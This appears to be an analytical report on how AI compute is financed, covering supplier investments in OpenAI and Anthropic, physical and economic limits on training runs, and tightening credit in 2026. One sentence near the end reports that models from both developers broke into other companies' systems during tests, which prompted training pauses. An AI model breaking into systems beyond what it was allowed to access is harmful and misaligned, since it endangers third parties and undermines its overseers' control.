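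Liu and Mishra's *Who's paying whom?* reports that Nvidia has also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio. Earlier reports put the guarantee under discussion at up to $250 billion. Nvidia pays no cash upfront for a guarantee, but it could lose more on one than on a $30 billion investment. If OpenAI defaulted on $105 billion of debt and lenders recovered 40% by selling the site, Nvidia would owe $63 billion. Nvidia's filings had shown only about $3.5 billion of guarantees, according to Mint's *Nvidia's $750 billion circular financing loop*.

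AMD agreed in October 2025 to let OpenAI, its customer, buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price rises. The last stage requires a share price of $600, at which all the shares would be worth $96 billion. The arrangement works like a rebate that AMD's existing shareholders pay for through dilution.

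Microsoft and Amazon both invest in OpenAI and sell it cloud services. Microsoft invested $10 billion in early 2023. In October 2025, it valued its stake of about 27% at $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. Amazon pledged to invest $50 billion in February 2026, with $15 billion up front. In the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon.

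Nvidia also supports the neoclouds that rent out its chips. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares and agreed to pay until April 2032 for any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, under a deal worth at least $6.3 billion. Nvidia invests in the Australian data-center builder Firmus, sells to it and buys from it, with a contract worth up to $30 billion over six years. Such contracts reassure lenders, but some of the demand that lenders see comes from the company that sold the chips.

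### How suppliers finance Anthropic

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by December 2030 if Anthropic meets revenue targets and conditions in its compute contracts. Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion in November 2025, when Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. AMD invested $5 billion in July 2026 in connection with an order for two gigawatts of its chips.

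Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's November 2026 listing. According to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*, Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, AMD bought $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron each bought $1 billion, and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $500 million. They paid the public offering price and received non-voting shares, whose holders Anthropic describes as "primarily strategic business partners". The money would pay Anthropic's compute bill for about eight months at the third-quarter rate.

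Amazon didn't take part, perhaps because its stake in Anthropic is close to the 12% limit in their agreements. That limit has already prevented $6.2 billion of Amazon's interest-free loans from converting into shares. When these loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

The next table compares what suppliers have invested or pledged with what their customers have promised to buy. Google's total includes the November shares, which use up half of its remaining $20 billion.

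| Supplier and customer | Invested or pledged | Purchase commitment | Purchases per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | $43 billion | $121.3 billion | $2.80 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $33 billion | $110 billion | $3.30 |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $6 billion | $44.9 billion | $7.50 |
| AMD and Anthropic | $7.5 billion | More than $20 billion | More than $2.70 |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | $43 billion, mostly notes | $161.2 billion | $3.70 |
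| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | $138 billion | $2.80 |

The $44.9 billion for Microsoft replaces the $31.4 billion given earlier. Even if Anthropic spent all the money from these five suppliers on the suppliers' products, it would cover only 29% of the commitments. Supplier money can help a developer sign a contract, but here customers and unrelated investors would have to pay the other $325 billion.

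Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion, which it will pay only as they deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

### Who pays the compute bill

Revenue and outside capital are interchangeable once an AI company has them, so any split of the compute bill between them depends on a convention. The one that attributes the least to the AI company's customers is to apply their revenue to all other expenses first and count only the remainder toward compute. Outside capital covers the rest of the bill, split between suppliers and other investors in proportion to what they have contributed.

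| Source of money for compute, third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 94% | 13% |
| Suppliers | 2% | 45% |
| Other investors | 4% | 42% |

Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million was about 6% of its $9.9 billion compute bill. thezvi puts the total Anthropic has raised at $141 billion. Amazon and Google supplied 29% of that, and the suppliers' share would be up to 40% if Microsoft and Nvidia had paid everything they pledged. If suppliers funded the same share of the operating loss, they covered about 2% of the compute bill in either case.

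The OpenAI column is much less certain because its compute bill for the quarter isn't public. The estimate assumes a bill of $12.5 billion, a quarter of its planned spending for 2026, and uses an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue. Amazon's first $15 billion and Nvidia's $30 billion made up 52% of the March funding round, excluding Amazon's conditional $35 billion. If the compute bill was instead $15 billion, customers covered 27% of it and suppliers 38%.

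OpenAI's loss excludes stock awards. On the same basis, Anthropic made a profit, so its customers covered all its costs. The share of OpenAI's compute bill covered by customers depends heavily on which costs its revenue is assumed to pay first. If revenue went to compute first, customers would have covered 80% of the $12.5 billion compute bill, and investors would have paid for staff and marketing instead.

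Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its customers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft use Claude themselves. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue. Even if all of that came from suppliers, revenue from other customers would still have covered about half of the third-quarter compute bill. Startup customers may also be paying with investors' money, and none of these figures show that revenue separately.

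Anthropic reached this position only recently. In the first half of 2025, outside capital must have covered at least half of its bill. By mid-2026, it had spent only about $10 billion of the money it had ever raised and had not drawn any of Google's $20 billion. Supplier money helped Anthropic through the years before its revenue surged, but paid for very little of the compute in use by late 2026.

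### The telecom lending of the late 1990s

Critics see similarities with Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment that lent billions of dollars to new telecom companies. The companies used the loans to buy Lucent's equipment, and its sales grew rapidly. When the borrowers ran out of cash and couldn't raise more, Lucent had to write off their debts and report huge losses. According to Mint, investors could sometimes learn more about these loans from the accounts of one borrower, Winstar, than from Lucent's own. Lucent's Canadian competitor Nortel also lent to customers.

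Foroohar's *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* describes how such lending made the downturn worse. Telecom and internet companies ordered more equipment than they needed at the time and later failed to repay the network equipment maker Cisco. Cisco then reduced its lending, and orders fell further. Cisco's exposure was $1.3 billion in March 2001. For comparison, Foroohar cites the research firm MacroStrategy's estimate that Nvidia's vendor financing has grown 1,600% in three years to just under $700 billion.

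The comparison exaggerates the difference. Nvidia can't have handed over $700 billion in cash, because that is nearly two years of its data-center revenue at the rate Cahn used in July 2026. Its deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Firmus described above total at most about $195 billion. Just over $50 billion of this is shares, and most of the rest is the Ohio guarantee, which costs Nvidia nothing unless OpenAI defaults. The $700 billion presumably includes many other commitments that Nvidia may never have to pay. Even $195 billion is far more than Cisco's exposure, though Nvidia is also a much larger company.

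If demand falls, a supplier that has invested in its customers loses sales at the same time as its shares in those customers lose value. The lost sales would probably hurt more. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose the $18 billion it invested, which is less than half of Amazon's operating cash flow in the third quarter. It would also lose most of a $110 billion contract, for which it may already have bought chips.

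### The case for the suppliers

Suppliers have good reasons to invest in their customers. They often understand a customer's technical needs better than an outside investor does, and the customer secures scarce capacity. In iG's *Qual o risco do investimento 'circular' entre empresas de IA* (2026), Jan Frederik Slijkerman of the Dutch bank ING sees no systemic risk and argues that the financial strength of Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet reduces the danger. Lucent's customers also had to repay loans, whereas a developer that sells shares has no repayments to default on.

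In a leaked memo quoted by Jacobs in *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers*, Nvidia said that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". But it wrote this while the $100 billion investment was still planned. If Nvidia guarantees a customer's debt, it risks losses much like a lender's, without a shareholder's possible gains.

The claim that suppliers invest out of profits has also weakened. Amazon and Alphabet both had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 and raised outside money, so some of the money they invest in developers now comes indirectly from their own lenders and shareholders. They could still absorb the loss of their Anthropic shares.

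Foroohar thinks vendor financing tends to amplify booms and busts but rarely causes a full financial crisis. If Nvidia reduces its support, she expects the smaller companies around it to suffer most.

### Evidence of real demand

Paying users are better evidence of demand than busy chips. Anthropic's shortage of compute and the rise in H100 rents suggest that AI developers aren't leaving equipment idle the way many telecom companies did. However, most of Anthropic's compute doesn't serve customers, and developers can use investors' money to keep chips busy with research even if few customers want the results. Revenue from companies that neither supply the developer nor depend on venture capital would be a more reliable measure of demand, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish it.

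Unrelated investors provide another check, because they gain nothing from additional chip sales. Investors in Anthropic's public offering paid the same price as the suppliers. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* reports that demand neared seven times the shares on offer. Suppliers therefore didn't set Anthropic's valuation by themselves. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, because Amazon and Nvidia pledged about two-thirds of its $122 billion round in March.

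Viram Shah, who runs the investment platform Vested Finance, expects trouble to appear first in the lending market. He told Mint that the early signs would be canceled bond sales, higher interest rates and downgrades, followed by renegotiated compute contracts and smaller data centers. Junior lenders already charge Anthropic more for chip financing than they did in June.

Anthropic's future accounts will show more directly whether its purchases depend on its suppliers' financing. If Anthropic pays its suppliers from revenue and leaves Google's remaining $10 billion and Broadcom's notes largely unused, they don't. But if it begins to pay its rent to Broadcom with notes at 9% interest while its revenue growth slows, it will be in much the same position as Lucent's customers.

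## How total AI spending compares with physical limits and the size of the economy

Bonds, private credit and supplier financing determine who pays for chips and data centers, but they can't shorten the wait for a power line or raise total spending above what the world economy can spare. These limits apply to all developers together, however well any one of them is financed.

### Physical limits on a training run in 2030

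In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow by 2030. It assumed that runs would last two to nine months and that one company could secure only part of the available power and chips.

| Limit | Supply available | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across several US regions | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
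| Chip production | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Communication delays | Not a matter of supply | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

These ranges are the basis for Epoch AI's figure of 2e29 FLOP. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

A run of that size needs 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on a cluster rated at 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030. It also expected a less precise number format to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Developers could afford the power plants, since power would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Connecting the plants is harder, because new US transmission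 lines typically take about ten years and new plants recently waited five years on average for a grid connection.

High-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor were the bottlenecks in chip production. Data was the least certain limit. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, 30 times as many as the largest known training set in 2024. Developers enlarge models and datasets together, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the compute. Images and video would add more data, and Epoch AI left out AI-generated text.

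Communication delays limit how many steps a training run of fixed length can complete, because chips have to exchange results at every layer of the model for every batch of data. Putting more data in each batch does little to make up for this beyond a certain batch size.

Later work has changed these estimates little. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI thought in April 2025 that power was more likely to run short than chips or capital. By September, Epoch AI thought the technical obstacles could be overcome until 2030 and called investment the largest uncertainty. It extended the trend in training compute to project a run of 1e29 FLOP by 2030.

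The largest data centers are growing somewhat more slowly than training runs have. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, computing power at the largest site grows about 3.2-fold a year. To keep increasing training compute four- or fivefold a year, developers would have to train for longer or spread a run across several sites.

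### The room left for OpenAI and Anthropic

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million were running, and the two companies used 2.9 million of them, or 18%. A six-month delay would lower the number running to about 12 million and raise the companies' share to 24%.

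The rest serves smaller developers, open models, recommendation systems and other uses. Anthropic and OpenAI can take over some of this capacity and grow faster than the industry for a while, even if chip production doesn't increase. This may be expensive, because other customers have reserved much of the capacity under long-term contracts.

Suppose the two companies' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Starting from 20%, their share after t years is

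20% × (4/3)^t.

The developer's share of the world's AI compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The limit comes sooner if its rivals grow as fast. The five largest developers together used about 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2025, and at the same growth rates they would need all of the world's compute after about 3.3 years.

World compute may also stop tripling each year. Hyperscaler spending has grown about 70% a year and price-performance improves 30% a year, so the compute they buy grows by a factor of only 2.2 each year. If the world's total grew at that rate, Anthropic and OpenAI could quadruple their compute each year only until autumn 2028, when they would be using all of it.

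### Spending as a share of world output

Once the two companies can't take a larger share of the world's compute, their own compute can quadruple each year only if the world's does too. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year. If price-performance improves 30% a year, spending would have to roughly triple each year, since 4/1.3 is about 3.1.

AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The table projects this spending from $1 trillion, assuming world output is $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5% a year in dollars.

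| Year | Spending grows 1.7 times a year (compute 2.2 times) | Spending grows 2.3 times a year (compute 3 times) | Spending grows 3.1 times a year (compute 4 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2027 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 2028 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| 2029 | 3.5% | 8.8% | 21% |
| 2030 | 5.7% | 19% | 61% |

Fourfold growth becomes implausible by 2029. Even threefold growth, which Epoch AI assumes in its illustration, would absorb about a fifth of world output by 2030. If price-performance improved 49% a year, its average from 2023 to 2025, threefold growth would still absorb 11% of world output. The two companies can therefore probably keep outgrowing the industry for less than five years.

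The starting figure depends on what counts as AI spending. Using a broader definition, the research firm Gartner forecasts $1.56 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026 and $2.40 trillion in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. Starting from $1.56 trillion would make the dates in each column less than a year earlier. Some of the growth is also inflation, as Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise 81% in 2027 partly because memory is becoming more expensive.

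Most forecasts are close to the slowest column or below it. The research firm TrendForce expects capital spending at nine American and Chinese cloud companies to rise 106% to $957 billion in 2026, then 60% to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The bank UBS thinks growth could peak in 2027, according to The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*.

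Apollo's chief economist, Slok, expects an even sharper slowdown, based on analysts' consensus. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Slok, 2026) puts hyperscaler spending at roughly 3% of US GDP in every year from 2027 to 2029. Spending would then grow only as fast as the economy, and the compute these companies buy would grow by little more than 30% a year.

### Railroads, telecoms and housing

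Historians and analysts usually measure earlier investment booms against US GDP. Telecom investment peaked around 2000 at 1.2% of GDP by Slok's measure, and at about 1.5% according to Wachter and Wachter (2026) in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five hyperscalers' capital spending equals 2.4% of US GDP in 2026 and will reach 3.4% in 2027. The hyperscaler figures somewhat overstate the American AI boom because they include spending abroad and on things other than AI.

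Telecoms were only part of the technology boom of the 1990s. Advisor Perspectives (2025) points out that companies also bought a lot of computers and software, and that the total increase in spending was much larger than the increase AI had caused by late 2025.

Estimates for railroads vary more. *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026) puts the 1870s boom at 2–3% of GDP, while Paul Kedrosky, an analyst cited by Advisor Perspectives, gives 6% for the late 1800s. Housing investment peaked at 6.6% in 2005, according to Slok.

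Epoch AI assumes in its power projections that half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States. If half of the spending is there too, growth of 1.7 times a year would take US AI spending past both the railroad and housing peaks in 2029, to about 7% of US GDP. Quadrupling compute each year would require US spending to reach about 14% of GDP in 2028. Owners also have to replace AI chips after a few years, whereas houses and railroad tracks last for decades.

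### Which limit comes first

If developers spend a constant share of revenue on compute and use a constant share of that compute for final training runs, revenue growth determines how large a run they can afford. The next table starts from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 and assumes that price-performance improves 30% a year. The third column assumes that world compute grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, and the last column starts from the two companies' combined run rate of about $130 billion in October 2026.

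| Yearly revenue growth | Affordable run in mid-2030 | OpenAI and Anthropic need all the world's compute | Their revenue in late 2030 as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6e28 FLOP | 2035 | 1.4% |
| 3 times | 4.5e29 FLOP | Autumn 2028 | 7% |
| 4 times | 1.9e30 FLOP | Late 2027 | 23% |

If revenue doubles each year, money will limit training runs before physical constraints do. Developers couldn't afford a 2e29 FLOP run until autumn 2031, although it would probably be physically possible by 2030.

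If revenue triples, the two companies could afford that run in late 2029, so power and chips would be a tighter limit than money. They would probably run short of compute even earlier, because they would need more than the world's supply in 2028. If revenue quadruples, they would run short within about a year, and their revenue couldn't keep growing at that rate until 2030 unless AI transformed the economy.

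Money limits the size of a training run in 2030 if revenue grows less than about 2.5 times a year, and physical supply limits it if revenue grows faster. This threshold is very uncertain because the physical limit is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the limit set by power in several regions is 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, which corresponds to thresholds from 1.6 to 4 times a year.

Recent growth is close to the line, at a yearly pace of about 2.4 times for Anthropic and almost three times for OpenAI.

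For the next two years, physical supply looks like a tighter limit than money for developers that can raise funds. The ratings agency Moody's finds that buyers have already reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. Grid connections can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe. After 2028, new memory factories and power plants should ease these shortages, while each further increase in spending will take a larger share of the economy. Money is therefore more likely to become the main limit toward the end of the decade.

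The two kinds of limit also interact, because shortages raise prices. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that equipment costs are already adding to cloud companies' budgets. A developer whose revenue grows more slowly than prices can therefore experience a physical shortage as a lack of money.

Even after total compute stops growing quickly, a developer could still do one very large training run by taking chips away from experiments and customers. A 120-day run of 2e29 FLOP would need 34 million H100-equivalents, which would be roughly 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2029 if the total grows 2.2 times a year. The developer couldn't get another tenfold increase by reassigning chips in this way.

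### The case that AI pays for its own growth

All these limits assume that the world economy grows at its usual pace. If AI could do most human work, the economy might grow much faster and support far more spending. Epoch AI's 2024 study puts the world's labor compensation at about $60 trillion a year and argues that capturing even a fraction of it would justify investing trillions. Its 2025 report cites a simplified economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work. In that model, the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than 10% of world output.

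Wachter and Wachter use the spending itself as evidence. They assume that companies invest only as much as they expect to earn back, then calculate how much more productive AI capital must have become to justify what the five hyperscalers are spending. The required factor is

B = (I/K + 1 - δ) / (1 + 3δ).

I is their capital spending from 2024 to 2027, about $2.45 trillion. K is their capital before the boom, which Wachter and Wachter put at $620 billion, and δ is yearly depreciation of 25%. B comes to about 2.7. Wachter and Wachter then allow for up to two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance.

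| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $0.4 trillion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3.2 trillion |

Even in these scenarios, investment would not support unlimited growth in compute. Without another jump, it would fall to little more than half of the five companies' 2026 spending. With two jumps, it would level off at $3.2 trillion a year, but quadrupling world compute each year would require more than $9 trillion in 2028.

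The argument is also partly circular, because it infers AI's future value from the beliefs of the companies investing in it. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be in a bubble, as managers were when companies laid too much optical fiber in the late 1990s. Each company may also be building for a market that only one of them can win, in which case their combined spending overstates what AI will earn.

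Economic data don't yet show the productivity gains this case requires. UBS estimates that AI infrastructure spending added about 0.75 percentage points to US growth in the first half of 2026, but it finds little clear evidence that AI has raised overall productivity. Building data centers adds to GDP whether or not customers find the data centers useful. For world compute to keep quadrupling, spending would have to equal about half of today's global labor compensation by 2029. The gains from using AI would therefore have to become very large within about two years.

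## How a shortage of funding would slow compute growth

If developers' revenue grows less than about 2.5 times a year, money will probably limit training compute later in the decade. A funding shortage would start with customers and lenders and take more than a year to reach chip factories, because payments would continue under contracts signed before the shortage. The times in the table are rough estimates based on contract terms and events in 2026.

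| Step | Time after the previous step | What delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue misses the forecast | Visible within a quarter | Subscriptions and long-term customer contracts |
| Lenders ask for more | Days to weeks | Loans that lenders have already committed |
| New funding rounds shrink | One to three months | Cash from earlier rounds |
| Developers renegotiate compute contracts | Three months to several years | Notice periods and minimum payments |
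| Cloud companies cut orders | Six months to two years | Half-built data centers and purchase commitments |
| Chip makers cut output | Six months or more | Unfilled orders |

The shortest times add up to about a year and a half. The steps can also overlap, since a cloud company may cut its orders as soon as its share price falls.

Funding would fall short if revenue merely grew more slowly than developers expected when they ordered their compute. Anthropic would notice the slowdown within weeks, because most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage.

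Lenders react fastest. On November 5, 2026, as AI shares fell sharply, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). But higher rates affect only new loans. Lenders agreed to Anthropic's chip financing in June, for example, and will keep paying it out on those terms until summer 2027.

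New fundraising shrinks gradually. QTS, a data-center operator that Blackstone owns, wanted to borrow $800 million in autumn 2026 and settled for about $300 million. Freedom Bunker's *First Junk, Now Investment Grade* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some investors disliked the price and others couldn't buy any more QTS debt. Blackstone could have offered a much higher yield, but it borrows often and didn't want to make its other debt more expensive. Published interest rates can understate how much credit has tightened when borrowers accept smaller loans instead of paying more.

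Banks also need time to free up money for new loans. In Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, a lending executive at a large European bank says the bank is close to its limit on lending to the technology sector. Selling a loan or passing on its risk can take five months.

Compute contracts differ in how easily a customer can leave. Anthropic can end its SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it must pay Amazon and Google the full amount even if it uses less. Some contracts let the customer leave if the data center opens too late, and Bloomberg found limits on the delay of three months and 180 days. Oracle has issued a force-majeure notice, which claims relief because of events outside its control, so that it can defer payments if a data center in New Mexico opens late. A customer with disappointing revenue has a strong reason to leave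 a late project if its contract allows, so lenders could see the project lose its tenant when a new one is hardest to find.

Cloud companies can stop ordering chips within months, but they usually finish data centers that are well under way. UBS estimates that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity additions expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters. Decisions made in late 2026 therefore mainly affect compute two years later.

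Chip makers would probably cut output last. Xataka's *El nuevo cuello de botella de la IA* reports that AI memory is almost sold out through 2028, and that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, thinks the chip shortage may not ease until 2028 or 2029. As long as buyers are waiting for chips, another buyer will take any that a struggling company cancels.

### Flat spending still adds compute

If companies stop increasing their spending, the world's compute keeps growing, because each year's purchases add to the chips already in use. Suppose the stock of compute tripled over the past year from 1 unit to 3, which means that year's spending bought 2 units. If price-performance improves 30% a year, the same annual spending buys 2.6 units in the first year after that, 3.4 in the second and 4.4 in the third.

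| | Compute keeps tripling | Spending stays flat | Spending halves, then stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After one year | 9 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| After two years | 27 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| After three years | 81 | 13.4 | 8.2 |
| Time for a tenfold increase | 2.1 years | 5.4 years | 7.5 years |

The example doesn't account for chips wearing out. If the oldest unit stopped working during a tenfold increase with flat spending, the increase would take about a month longer. The example also assumes that lower spending slows growth immediately, but data centers already under construction would keep growth closer to the old trend for the first year or two.

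If training runs grow in line with the stock, a developer that trains with 5e27 FLOP in early 2027 would reach 5e28 in mid-2032 with flat spending and in mid-2034 with halved spending. On the current trend, it would get there in the second half of 2028.

Halving spending from the 2026 level of almost $800 billion would be a severe cut. It would leave the five hyperscalers spending about $400 billion a year, less than the $490 billion they spent in the twelve months to May 2026. They probably wouldn't have to cut that much even if lenders stopped lending. Their combined operating cash flow is about $725 billion a year, and another year of 23% growth would bring it to about $890 billion, enough to keep spending at the 2026 level. But Oracle couldn't sustain its spending from its own cash flow, and part of the others' cash flow comes from AI developers that might also have to cut back.

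The loss UBS describes is milder than either case. If a stock of compute was going to triple in a year and 30% of the additions never arrived, it would still grow 2.4-fold.

### What slower compute growth does to AI agents

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. It uses a measure from the research organization METR called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes with 50% reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate.

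In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, then

growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of R&D compute,

where c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

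Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose almost in a straight line with training compute, with a similar slope in both families. The trend leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the evidence decisive.

In OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its compute spending, growth slows from about 2028. In a projection based on that forecast, agents would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

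In the flat-spending example, the doubling time would lengthen under this model from seven months to about 12 in the first year and 19 in the third. This may be too pessimistic. The model assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress, so it rules out the possibility of AI systems improving algorithms rapidly without more compute. Measurements from 2026 also put the doubling time since 2024 at only three to four months. Compute hasn't grown correspondingly faster, so something else must have contributed to the speedup, and a funding shortage might slow that contribution less.

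### Shares and borrowing costs in autumn 2026

Lenders became more cautious in 2026 even though revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was still growing quickly. Bloomberg's *AI Debt Investors Show Signs of Fatigue After $300 Billion Binge* reported in spring that investors were asking for earlier repayment, limits on construction costs and guarantees from companies such as Google. By the end of September, AI borrowers just below investment grade were paying 9% to 10%, and weaker ones could expect to pay up to 15%, according to CNA's *AI borrowers face tough sell in risky corners of US credit market*.

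Interest rates have also risen for safer borrowers. Yields on the highest-rated data-center bonds went from below 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% in autumn. That increase raises the payments on a 20-year loan with equal yearly installments by about 18%, and the data center's owner often can't raise the rent because long leases fix it. Government bond yields rose as well, so only part of the increase reflects worries about AI.

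Several deals shrank or became more expensive. The neocloud Volta had to pay more than 11% on a $5 billion loan, and Bloomberg counted at least 18 data-center financings with double-digit yields. Another neocloud, Nscale, postponed its stock-market listing to December because potential lenders wanted tougher terms for financing the data center it is building for Anthropic. Hock Tan warned in October that a shortage of money could hold back AI more than a shortage of chips or electricity.

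AI shares have fallen steeply since the Nasdaq Composite peaked on October 6. On November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026)). By November 25, an index of chip makers was more than 43% below its June record, and Anthropic's shares had traded as low as $73.85, or 11% below their offer price (CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026)). Dell's shares fell even after it raised its annual forecasts for the third time in a year.

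These falls are weak evidence that developers' revenue will disappoint, because much else happened at the same time. Voters had backed limits on data centers, the US government proposed new tariffs, inflation rose, and Nvidia had a leadership crisis. Limits on construction would slow compute growth even if funding were plentiful.

There is also considerable evidence against a general shortage of money. Anthropic's heavily oversubscribed listing went ahead on a day when the main US share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*). SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt for chips in mid-November, according to Business Standard. By early December, AI companies had sold more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, and chips were still scarce. Lenders still have plenty of money for strong borrowers but now charge weak ones much more.

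OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026, but for safety reasons, after their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. A developer that pauses for safety still pays for its chips and can resume training once it has better safeguards. Slower growth in training compute in late 2026 would therefore be poor evidence of a funding shortage unless spending on compute also slowed.

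### Neoclouds, single-tenant data centers and OpenAI

Bond spreads show which companies investors expect a funding shortage to hurt first. The table gives the increase in spreads over the three months to early December, from Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* and *Rechenzentrums-Anleihen* (2026).

| Borrower | Increase in spread |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 5.57 percentage points |
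| Galaxy's Helios data center, leased to CoreWeave | 2.90 percentage points |
| Oracle | 1.78 percentage points |
| Data-center projects, median | 1.18 percentage points |
| Black Pearl data center, leased to Amazon | 0.61 percentage points |
| Chip makers, median | 0.30 percentage points |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, median | 0.15 percentage points |

Neoclouds are the most exposed to a funding shortage because they borrow to buy chips and have no older business to repay the debt. CoreWeave sold bonds at 9.75% early in the year, and investors now want about 17.5%. On a five-year loan with equal yearly installments, the higher rate would add about 21% to the payments, more than CoreWeave could easily pass on to customers. CoreWeave plans no more unsecured borrowing at such yields through 2027.

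CoreWeave can still borrow against Nvidia chips. It expects its next such loan to cost 7% to 7.5% and cover more than 90% of the related capital spending. Smaller neoclouds may not get such terms. Elon Musk has warned that hundreds of them could fail, though his company SpaceX also rents out chips and would gain from having fewer competitors.

Data centers with a single tenant come next. If the tenant leaves, the owner has no other income from the building, so spreads rose much more for the site leased to CoreWeave than for the one leased to Amazon. A strong tenant doesn't remove the risk that the building opens late. S&P downgraded the developer Edged Compute's bonds after a delayed grid connection postponed the opening of its Chicago site to 2028. QTS's debt for a data center it built for Microsoft has become more expensive since April, while the cost of Microsoft's own debt has barely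 changed.

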